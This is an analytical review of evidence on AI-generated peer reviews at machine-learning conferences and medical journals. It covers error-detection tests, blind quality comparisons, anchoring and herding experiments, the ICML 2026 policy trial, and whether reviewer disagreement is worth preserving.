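Committee members saw the AI reviews as a complement to human ones. Among them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was weak judgement of novelty and significance. One author wrote that the AI review sometimes leaned toward "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". This is a serious fault in an example that reviewers might imitate, because an area chair needs to know which of a paper's problems are fatal.

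### Why the survey cannot show influence

Only 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not and the rest were neutral. The low figure is only limited reassurance about undue influence, because people often don't know what has influenced them. A reviewer who was anchored by the AI review could sincerely deny it, while another might answer yes because the review had pointed out a real mistake, which is what supporters want to happen.

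To measure how the AI reviews influenced human reviewers, AAAI would have needed a control group. It could have withheld the AI review from a random half of the papers, then compared the two halves on human scores and on how closely reviewers agreed. Every paper received an AI review, so nobody knows what the same reviewers would have concluded without one.

Even at face value, 13.8% is not negligible. If each reviewer independently had that chance of changing their view, a paper with four reviewers would have about a 45% chance that at least one did. It would also help to know how often a colleague's review changes a reviewer's view, since the committee's discussion is partly meant to change people's minds.

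### How many errors the AI reviews catch

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having a language model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. They compared the AAAI system with a single prompt asking for a review. Another model judged whether each review had identified the error.

| What the planted error affected | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
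|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The stages raised the detection rate from 0.43 to 0.64, but the final review sometimes left out errors that the system had already found. The significance stage alone caught 53% of the errors in its category, compared with 45% in the finished review. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested a different system and describes the same problem, with some errors appearing in the system's notes but not in its review. That system found only 27% of the planted errors, which was the highest rate among the systems compared.

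Human reviewers do badly on such tests too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which 221 reviewers at a general medical journal found, on average, two of eight planted weaknesses, and another 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In the second trial, 68% of the reviewers missed that the results did not support the conclusions. AAAI's 64% looks impressive by comparison, although the errors and fields were different.

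Planted errors are useful for testing AI reviewers because the tester knows the right answer and can identify a review that resembles a human one but misses the error. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue for this method in *Beyond Imitation*, because earlier research had mostly measured how closely AI reviews resembled human ones.

However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Teo and colleagues asked people to read 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into papers, and the readers judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. Most such tests also don't penalize false alarms, so a review that marks everything as wrong scores well.

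### Better than well-paid experts

King and Worthington compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before the authors submit them to a journal. The sample contained 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Former journal editors called the reviews among the best they had seen.

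Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each manuscript, one using the same instructions as the human experts and the other using a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews blind. King and Worthington ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same review won both times. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in all 132 pairs with a consistent result. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that giving GPT-5.5 the full manuscript barely changed the result. The AI reviews also won by wide margins in all seven areas it assessed, such as methods, framing and use of sources.

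An AI judge might favour AI prose, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Separately, they compared reviews of similar length. The AI reviews still did better in both checks. The length check matters because Goldberg and colleagues had shown that padding alone makes a review look better. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that AI had written any of the reviews, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

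The reviews also differed in accuracy. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the manuscripts contradicted 57 of 1,039 assessed claims in the AI reviews (5%) and 152 of 956 in the human reviews (16%). AAAI's survey respondents, however, thought AI reviews contained more technical errors than human ones. AAAI had different human reviewers and a different AI system, and a survey of impressions is a weaker test than checking each claim.

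In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) objects that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model generated the criteria for comparing reviews, and that the editors were probably not experts in the papers' subjects. Even so, he believes language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them on his own drafts.

The objection that the editors had not read the manuscripts matters most for an example review. They could tell whether a review was specific and constructive, but not whether it had found the paper's worst problem. The GPT-5.5 comparison with the full manuscript partly addresses this, but it relies on an AI's view of what matters.

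The human reviewers also had a narrower task than reviewers at a journal or conference. rapidPeer asked them to help authors revise, and told them not to focus on whether the paper met a particular journal's standard. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI gives authors better advice than experts do, but it did not test whether the AI would make better decisions about what to publish.

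### Harsh verdicts and missed flaws

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four language models review 200 anonymised articles and give a verdict on each. The articles were published in 2026 by 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them.

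These were the final versions of papers published in Nature, and they had already been through the major revision that first submissions to such journals often need. They could still have flaws, but a model that asks for major revision every time does not help an editor identify which papers need it.

When Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, each model found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Hamroun called their output an "uneven, framing- and model-dependent signal". The best model still found a larger share of flaws than human reviewers did in the medical trials. The worst did no better than a poor human reviewer, and a reviewer who saw only its report might not know that.

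Other tests also found large differences between models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of planted errors when asked for an ordinary free-form review, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%. Two freely available models trained specifically to review machine-learning papers found less than 3%, even in that field. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers described figures that the researchers had not given them. A novice who took such a review as an example would see a confident discussion of evidence that the reviewer had never examined.

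### Comparisons at journals

King and Worthington cite two 2026 comparisons of human and AI reviews at medical journals, with conflicting results. For 119 articles at BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues studied a cardiology journal, where editors rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones.

The cardiology comparison used 40 manuscripts, half of them accepted and half rejected. Zancanaro and colleagues had Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini review each one in "deep research" mode, in which the model spends several minutes searching and reasoning. They then rewrote the AI and human reviews in a common format, and two editors scored them without knowing their origin. AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues count AI as ahead in five of seven categories, including precision, balance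 and suggestions for improvement. One weakness is that the people who reformatted the reviews knew which were which, and could have unintentionally improved or damaged some of them.

The AI reviews' scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.9 compared with 2.0 for the human reviews. This is probably the best support for the idea of a quality floor, because a floor is meant to prevent bad reviews and does little for good ones. AAAI authors likewise rated the thoroughness of AI reviews more consistently.

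The AI's recommendation matched the journal's final decision for 67.5% of the manuscripts, close to the 71.9% for the majority view of the human reviewers. The human reviewers had an advantage, since their reports had helped the editors decide.

A third comparison favours humans by a wide margin. Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, gave 300 ophthalmology manuscripts to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, two much older models. Human reviewers did better on all four measures of quality. They recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, while each model recommended rejecting 2%. The models also repeated the same remarks across many papers. GPT-4o brought up novelty in 75% of its reviews and sample size in 60%.

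### Why the results differ

The comparisons used different models, gave them different tasks and measured different things:

| Study | AI reviewer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5, in several stages | Ratings by authors and committee members | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8, highest reasoning setting | Which review of a draft is better | AI ahead in 132 of 132 decided pairs |
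| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, deep research mode | Editors' marks, and match with the final decision | AI ahead on marks, about equal on decisions |
| BMJ Open comparison | ChatGPT | Detail and variety of points | Humans ahead |
| Moshirfar and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, one short prompt | Number of comments, detail, analysis and references | Humans ahead |
| Hamroun | Four models | Verdicts on published articles, and planted flaws found | Mostly harsh verdicts, and 17.0% to 60.5% of flaws found |

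The quality of an AI review depends a good deal on the model and its instructions. AAAI's system found one and a half times as many errors as a single prompt did. Moshirfar and colleagues asked models only for "major positive or negative comments" and a recommendation, then gave top marks for detail only to reviews that cited line numbers. The models, which had not been asked for line numbers, never cited any.

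The models' severity varied even more than their ability to find errors. They rejected almost nothing in ophthalmology, while one of Hamroun's models recommended major revision or rejection for every article. A reviewer who adopted the verdict in an example review could become too lenient or too harsh, depending on which model the venue had chosen. AAAI avoided the most direct form of this risk by leaving out scores.

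Results also depend on what a study compares the AI with. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with human ones, while the planted-flaw tests compared them with a known answer. An AI review can miss a third of the errors and still be better than an expert's, because experts miss more. The two October results therefore conflict less than they seem to, especially since Hamroun's range includes weak models.

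The comparison also depends on which human reviewers the AI is measured against. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had scientists judge every point in a set of AI and human reviews. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the highest-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. By this standard, a strong AI review is about as good as the best review an area chair would otherwise receive, and so better than most.

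Finally, counting points favors longer reviews. Fichtl and colleagues found a median of 36 concerns per GPT review and 11 per human review. The GPT reviews covered more of the human reviewers' concerns, but after an adjustment for length they did about as well as another human reviewer. AI reviews need not be this long. CMU's own reviewing system averages 4.7 points per review, and 95.5% of them counted as sound. A rival system averages 18.6 points, of which 57.6% counted as sound.

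### What reviewers might pick up from it

The best current systems can probably provide a good example of form, because their criticisms are specific and come with suggested remedies. Most reviewers could improve on both counts. But imitation could go too far. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT attached a proposed action to every weakness, while humans did so for 69% of theirs. The AI reviews also asked more often for additional experiments or analyses, where humans more often asked for clarification. A reviewer who copied these habits would write a more actionable report but also give the authors more work, some of it unnecessary.

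An AI review used as a guide to content has gaps that its readers cannot see. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting important clauses. Different models caught surprisingly different errors, so a review by any one model probably leaves out problems that another would have found. A reviewer can check each criticism in an AI review against the paper, but nothing in the review prompts them to look for the problems it missed.

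The example's effect therefore depends on how the reviewer uses it. A reviewer who reads the paper first and treats the AI review as a minimum may confirm a few of its points and add others, but one who treats it as complete may stop reading once their own list looks similar. Stopping is easier to justify when the AI review is long and polished. These studies evaluated the AI's reviews, and AAAI also asked people for their opinions of them, but none tested whether reading an AI review helped people write better reviews themselves.

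## Whether reviewers' verdicts follow the machine

A reviewer who reads in an AI review that a paper's main proof has a gap should lower the score if the gap is real. The worry is that the reviewer would lower it just as far if the gap were imaginary. That would be anchoring, a term psychologists first used more narrowly. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1974 that people who start from an initial value usually adjust it too little, even when it has nothing to do with the question. In peer review, the initial value can be the reviewer's own first score, a colleague's opinion or an AI review.

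Many cases fall between learning and anchoring, because it's reasonable to give some weight to a source that is usually right. In the comparison by King and Worthington, the manuscripts contradicted only 5% of the AI reviews' claims, so a reviewer who believed all of them would rarely be wrong. But the reviewer's report would then repeat the AI's assessment instead of giving the venue a second one.

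### A test that would separate the two

Researchers could test whether reviewers learn from AI comments or anchor on them by using papers whose faults are already known, such as papers with planted errors. Each reviewer would read a paper and give it a provisional score. The researchers would then randomly assign the reviewer to see no AI comment, a correct criticism or a false one. The false criticism would have to sound as confident as the correct one, be as hard to check and matter as much if it were true. Every reviewer, including those who saw no comment, could then revise their score.

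The invented scores below, on a six-point scale, show what the results might look like:

| Average final score | No AI point | Correct point | False point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who only learn | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Reviewers who are only anchored | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A mixture | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The three rows differ only in the last column. In the mixed case, a false criticism lowers the score by 0.4 points and a correct one lowers it by 1.0, so about 0.4 points of the drop occur whether or not the criticism is true.

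A fourth group could see only a score, without reasons, to test how much a verdict alone influences reviewers. The researchers should also read the final reviews, since a reviewer might repeat a false criticism without changing the score. They should test false praise too, because an AI review that wrongly calls an idea new could do as much damage as one that wrongly calls it old. Letting planted falsehoods affect decisions on real papers would be unethical, so the trial would have to use mock reviews or exclude the revised scores from those decisions.

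The existing trials each cover part of this design.

### Reviewers' own first scores

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested whether reviewers stick to a first score after learning that it rested on a mistake. They gave 108 computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, the same fake paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping sites. Half saw an animated graph of the main result. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, which made the tool look almost useless. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter had them reload the page and let them revise. The experimenter blamed a technical fault for the frozen graph, because reviewers might otherwise have marked the authors down for carelessness.

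The frozen graph lowered the scores. Reviewers who saw it rated the paper's evidence at 1.91 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.35 in the other group. After seeing the working graph, they raised this rating to 2.39. Their overall scores rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, close to the other group's 6.04. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who had seen the frozen graph changed their overall score. Among reviewers who were unsure of their assessment, the revised scores stayed about half a point below the others, but each group had only 13 such reviewers.

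The anchor here was also the reviewer's own opinion, and the new information was undeniably correct. The result is mildly encouraging in that reviewers who have committed to a score can still accept a valid correction, but it does not show whether they would resist an invalid one.

### Other reviewers' opinions

In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) used ICML 2020 to test whether the first person to speak in a discussion sways the outcome. They chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. For about half of the papers, picked at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion, and for the rest, the least favourable. They then asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in, so that both groups would have similar participants.

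The requests worked, since the reviewers who opened the discussion had initially given an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. Yet ICML accepted 21% of the papers with a favourable opener and 25% of those with a critical one. The difference was not statistically significant, and herding would have produced the opposite pattern.

The spread of a paper's scores did shrink by about a fifth during the discussion, though, no matter who started it, while the average score hardly changed. Closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers found the right answer. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which Hofer and colleagues had pairs of reviewers assess the quality of medical care. Discussion made reviewers agree more with their partners, but not with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had led reviewers to the right answer, agreement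 between pairs should have increased too.

These reviewers had all written their own reviews before the discussion and could read everyone else's, so they probably learned little from the opening comment. An AI review can influence reviewers more if it arrives before they have made up their minds.

The trial most like the false-point group in the test above concerns research funding. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, recruited 277 medical school faculty to review 47 real proposals. After scoring a proposal, most of them saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", that the researchers had invented and credited to other reviewers. The range always lay entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score, and it came with no arguments.

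Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of these reviews. In 30 control reviews, where reviewers simply had the chance to revise, nobody did. All but one of the changes were towards the invented scores, usually by one point on an eight-point scale. The researchers based the awards on the initial scores, but calculated that using the revised scores would have changed most of the winners.

The reviewers had reason to change their scores, since they believed that several colleagues had independently disagreed with them, and an average of several opinions is usually more accurate than one. But the invented scores contained no information about the proposals and came without reasons that the reviewers could check. The result is a good argument for leaving scores out of AI reviews, as AAAI did.

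Criticism also influenced reviewers more than praise did. They lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. If they respond to AI reviews the same way, a model that is too harsh might influence decisions more than one that is too generous.

### Wrong advice from a machine

Medical researchers have come closer to the full test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

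| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. If they had ignored the suggestions, they should have done about as well on these images as on those with correct suggestions, assuming both sets were equally difficult.

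The effect on peer reviewers is probably smaller. Someone rating a mammogram quickly picks one option from a short list, whereas a reviewer can test a criticism against the paper. But many reviewers are in a hurry, and some criticisms take hours to test. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer can easily check whether a paper omits a standard comparison, but it is much harder to check whether an idea is new or a lemma fails, and such points often decide the verdict.

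A venue also cannot rely on explanations to keep reviewers from deferring to an AI. According to the same review, giving reasons for an AI's decision does not consistently reduce deference and sometimes makes people trust wrong advice more. This matters for tools that offer example reviews, because those reviews consist almost entirely of reasons.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, and wrong advice left people less accurate than they were without help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased answers removed much of the gain. The less experienced people who benefit most from a tool also seem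 to be the ones it can most easily mislead, and many reviewers at machine-learning conferences are inexperienced.

People sometimes ignore a machine they should have followed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. The results may differ from those for the radiologists because the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, while the doctors had a tool they could consult. If so, an example review would influence reviewers more than a chatbot in another window, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

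Reviewers can also influence the machine. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had several Llama and Falcon models assess 98 health research papers, sometimes giving them a score in advance. The models copied that score only 32% of the time, but their own scores tended to move towards it. Where a supplied score raised a model's low rating to match the human experts', the model's written review usually became more positive too. So a reviewer who tells a chatbot "I'm leaning towards rejection, what do you think?" may get back partly their own view and mistake it for a second opinion.

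### Higher scores at ICLR 2024

The first large study of AI use and reviewers' verdicts suggested that AI made reviewers more generous. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 through GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector. After correcting for false positives, they estimated that reviewers had written at least 15.8% of them with AI help.

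They then compared reviews of the same paper, so that differences between papers could not explain the result. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted review and a human one gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time, where 50% would mean that neither kind of review tended to score higher.

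To see whether this affected decisions, Russo Latona and colleagues matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The papers in each pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For papers near the borderline, the gap was 4.9 points.

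The direction fits what some models do when they review alone. Fichtl and colleagues found that models gave ICLR papers higher ratings than human reviewers did. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, although nobody had asked it for a recommendation. They appeared in 16 of 50 GPT reviews and 44 of 192 human ones. But models vary, and the ones Hamroun tested were mostly harsh.

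The 2024 study's main weakness is that reviewers chose whether to use AI. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. People who use a chatbot may be busier, less expert or kinder than their colleagues, and might have given higher scores anyway. A reviewer with few objections might also be more willing to have AI write them up. Only random assignment can rule out these explanations, and ICML tried it two years later.

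### The trial at ICML 2026

The trial compared ICML's ban on LLMs with its permissive policy, which let reviewers use LLMs to understand papers and polish text but not to judge papers. Authors could insist on the ban, and reviewers could state a preference. Kim and colleagues randomised in two ways, both limited to cases where the authors and reviewers had left the choice open.

Authors were willing to let reviewers use LLMs on 16,877 ICML main-track papers. ICML randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to the policy banning LLM use and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy. Comparing the two groups shows whether a paper fares differently under the two policies.

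ICML randomly placed 1,008 reviewers under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. All of them would accept either policy, and all their assigned papers permitted LLMs. To see whether the two groups judged the same paper differently, Kim and colleagues looked at the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Same paper: permissive reviewers minus banned ones |
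|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The policy made practically no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, depending on the comparison. Area chairs rated these reviews 0.08 points higher in the comparison between papers, but no higher in the comparison between reviewers of the same paper.

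Even the 0.08 difference may partly reflect the length of the reviews, since it halved when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. Goldberg and colleagues had already shown that padding alone raises such ratings. The ratings were also biased in the other direction, because ICML instructed area chairs on its form to give the lowest mark to a review that appeared to be entirely machine-written.

This study provides the best evidence so far about real decisions. It covers reviewers' own use of LLMs, whereas the ICLR 2025 trial tested comments on finished drafts. It does not support the fear that permitting limited LLM use will noticeably change how many papers a conference accepts.

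### What the reviewers reported

After the review process ended, Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,486 participants, 1,311 of them reviewers. Among the reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted breaking the rules.

Some of Kim and colleagues' respondents said that a model had affected their opinion of a paper. Asked whether any of their LLM use might have been inappropriate, one said they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Another no longer felt they fully owned the review. Kim and colleagues write that respondents frequently raised such concerns, but give no count. These answers include only the influence that people noticed, and the same limit applies to the 13.8% of AAAI committee respondents who said an AI review had changed their evaluation.

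Among users, 83.7% said they had read and verified the model's output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. Using an LLM had made them more confident in their evaluation, according to 57.2%. But in the trial, average confidence was almost the same under both policies. Users may have overestimated the effect, or too few reviewers may have changed their behaviour for the effect to show in the averages.

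Of the reviewers who had avoided LLMs and explained why, 22.2% mentioned independent judgement, ownership or responsibility. Some did not want a model's output to "bias" them. A few worried that widespread use would reduce the range of perspectives in peer review.

The survey also covered area chairs, to whom ICML had given no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 who answered, 75 had used one. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked it to synthesise the reviewers' perspectives during the discussion. This could affect verdicts more than anything an individual reviewer does, because an area chair's summary of a dispute may determine how it ends. The trial can't show whether it does, because its two policies applied only to reviewers.

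### A comparison of policies, not of uses

The trial measured the effect of changing a conference's rules, which is what an organiser needs to know. This differs from the effect of consulting an LLM, because many reviewers behaved the same way under either rule. Among the randomised reviewers, Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, so by this measure the policy changed how only about one review in eight was written.

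As a rough calculation, suppose that AI assistance caused the 0.14-point difference at ICLR 2024, which is equivalent to about 0.08 points on ICML's shorter scale. If the policy changed one review in eight, the two groups of reviewers should have differed by only 0.01 points on average, but the trial's margin of error for that comparison was about 0.07 points either way. Even if the policy raised the share of reviewers using LLMs from 22.5% to 91.5%, as the survey suggests, the expected difference would be about 0.05 points, still within the margin.

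The ICML result does not refute the 2024 finding, although the two may seem to conflict. The 2024 study may have found a real but small effect, or only a difference between people who use AI and people who don't. The comparison between papers has a smaller margin of error, but it dilutes any effect, because papers under the permissive policy could have reviewers who were working under the ban.

The permissive policy also excluded the uses most likely to change a verdict. Reviewers were not allowed to ask an LLM for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, and few survey respondents said they had done so. ICML did not show anyone a complete AI review. The trial therefore provides some evidence about polishing and explanation, but very little about example reviews. NeurIPS is testing more direct forms of help in its 2026 experiment.

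### Agreement behind equal averages

Reviewers could also have come to agree more without the average score changing, for example if scores of 2, 4 and 6 all became 4. Kim and colleagues did not compare how closely reviewers of the same paper agreed.

Their figures still offer an indirect clue. When a paper's reviewers disagree, their high and low scores partly cancel out, and the average ends up near the middle of the scale. When they agree, good papers get high averages and weak papers low ones. So if LLM use made reviewers agree more, while individual scores stayed as varied as before, the papers' averages should have become more spread out.

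For a paper with $n$ reviewers, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual scores across the conference and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores that two reviewers give the same paper. A higher $\rho$ means more agreement, and it increases the spread of the averages.

At ICML, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy, a small difference that could be chance. They were no more spread out when reviewers could use LLMs, which counts against a large increase in agreement. This is an inference from the published figures, not a result that Kim and colleagues report.

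The inference depends on individual scores having stayed as varied as before, and they might not have. The following example assumes four reviewers per paper, about ICML's average, and uses invented values of $\sigma$ and $\rho$ chosen to match the observed spread under the ban.

| Case | Spread of individual scores ($\sigma$) | Correlation between reviewers ($\rho$) | Spread of paper averages |
|---|---|---|---|
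| Starting point | 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| More agreement, individual scores as varied as before | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| More agreement, fewer extreme scores | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

A trial of this size would easily have detected the second case but would have missed the third. The third is plausible, because a reviewer who consults a cautious model might both agree with colleagues more often and give fewer scores of 1 and 6.

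The evidence is also weaker because the permissive policy allowed a mix of reviewers, only some of whom could use an LLM. If only two of a paper's four reviewers could use one, any extra agreement would mostly be between those two. Scores also show only whether verdicts became more alike, not whether reviewers raised the same points.

ICML could check most of this with data it already holds, by comparing how much each paper's reviewers disagreed under each policy. If reviewers disagreed less under the permissive policy, the organisers would still have to find out whether those reviewers were right more often.

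## When disagreement between reviewers is worth keeping

More agreement between reviewers helps a conference if their disagreements are mostly noise, but harms it if the area chair can learn something about the paper from those disagreements. The best evidence on how much reviewers disagree comes from two experiments at NeurIPS, in which the organisers sent the same papers to two independent committees.

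### The same papers, judged twice

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger one from 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by two committees | 166 | 882 |
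| Papers with opposite decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Opposite decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

Two committees that picked papers at random would still agree on most of them, because each would reject most papers. The real committees agreed more often than that, but different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

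Two committees that reviewed the same papers in 2021 agreed least about the best ones. One chose 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. For another 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, yet the two reached opposite decisions. A panel's unanimity is therefore weaker evidence for its decision than an area chair may think.

Disagreement between review committees has not clearly increased as the field has grown. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores to simulate second committees for ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. It estimated that 20–25% of decisions would change, with no robust trend over that period. The method probably underestimates disagreement. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% at NeurIPS 2021, where the comparable observed figure was 26.6%.

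### The case for calling it noise

Authors have good reason to resent decisions that depend on which reviewers they get. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences, especially early in their careers, when their luck has had little time to even out. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers*, a simulation study of journal reviewing, concludes that differences between reviewers create a "luck of the draw" that none of the simulated systems could counteract effectively. On this view, a tool that makes reviewers more consistent is an improvement even if it teaches them nothing, because similar papers would at least get similar treatment.

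Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions can be consistently wrong. For example, two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would agree perfectly. They argue that since reviewers will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the process does not always discriminate against the same type of paper.

They also checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions after seven years. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak correlation among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). Reviewers seemed better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Citations are a crude measure of merit, and the narrow range of scores among accepted papers would hide part of any relationship. Still, a tool that got two committees to agree on the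 top papers might only be making them agree on a ranking that has little to do with the papers' later influence.

It also matters what the committees disagreed about. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. Nearly all the cases were of three kinds:

- The paper was borderline, and one committee felt slightly more generous. This accounted for 48% of the multiple-choice answers.
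- The committees disagreed about how much the contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were.
- One committee found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as a faulty proof or very similar earlier work.

A borderline paper could reasonably go either way, so little is lost if a tool decides. Missing an error is a failure, so a tool that found the error would help. It is harder to say what a tool should do when reviewers disagree about a paper's worth. Respondents said that the other committee had been right in only 7% of the answers, and stood by the original decision in 45%.

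### Reviewers who differ for good reasons

The philosopher Carole Lee gives the main defence of such disputes in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012). She responds to psychologists who treat a panel of reviewers as a measuring instrument and calculate its reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same submission. For grant proposals, the studies she cites found values between 0.19 and 0.37. Intelligence tests have a reliability above 0.9, and Rorschach inkblot tests about 0.2. Some psychologists wanted reviewers to reach 0.8.

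Lee objects that this comparison wrongly assumes every submission has a single underlying quality that all reviewers are trying to measure. For example, an editor may deliberately choose a statistician and a subject specialist. If the statistics are poor and the theory is excellent, their ratings should differ, because they have assessed different parts of the paper.

Second, reviewers may share a criterion but apply it differently. Lee draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who observed that two scientists can both value accuracy and still disagree about which theory is more accurate, because they care about different phenomena. Similarly, one reviewer may call a paper novel for its method while another finds it unoriginal because the result was predictable.

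Lee cites a study by Fiske and Fogg of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely made the same criticism or contradicted each other. They mostly wrote about different things. The authors and the editor learned more from the two reviews together than from either one, although a conference that looked only at the scores would call the reviews unreliable.

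*Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (Lee, 2015) examines how reviewers combine a paper's strengths and weaknesses on several criteria into one overall score. If most reviewers give one criterion priority, the field will favour papers that do well on it, whether or not anybody chose that policy. A tool that taught every reviewer the same weighting could make scores more consistent while entrenching such a bias.

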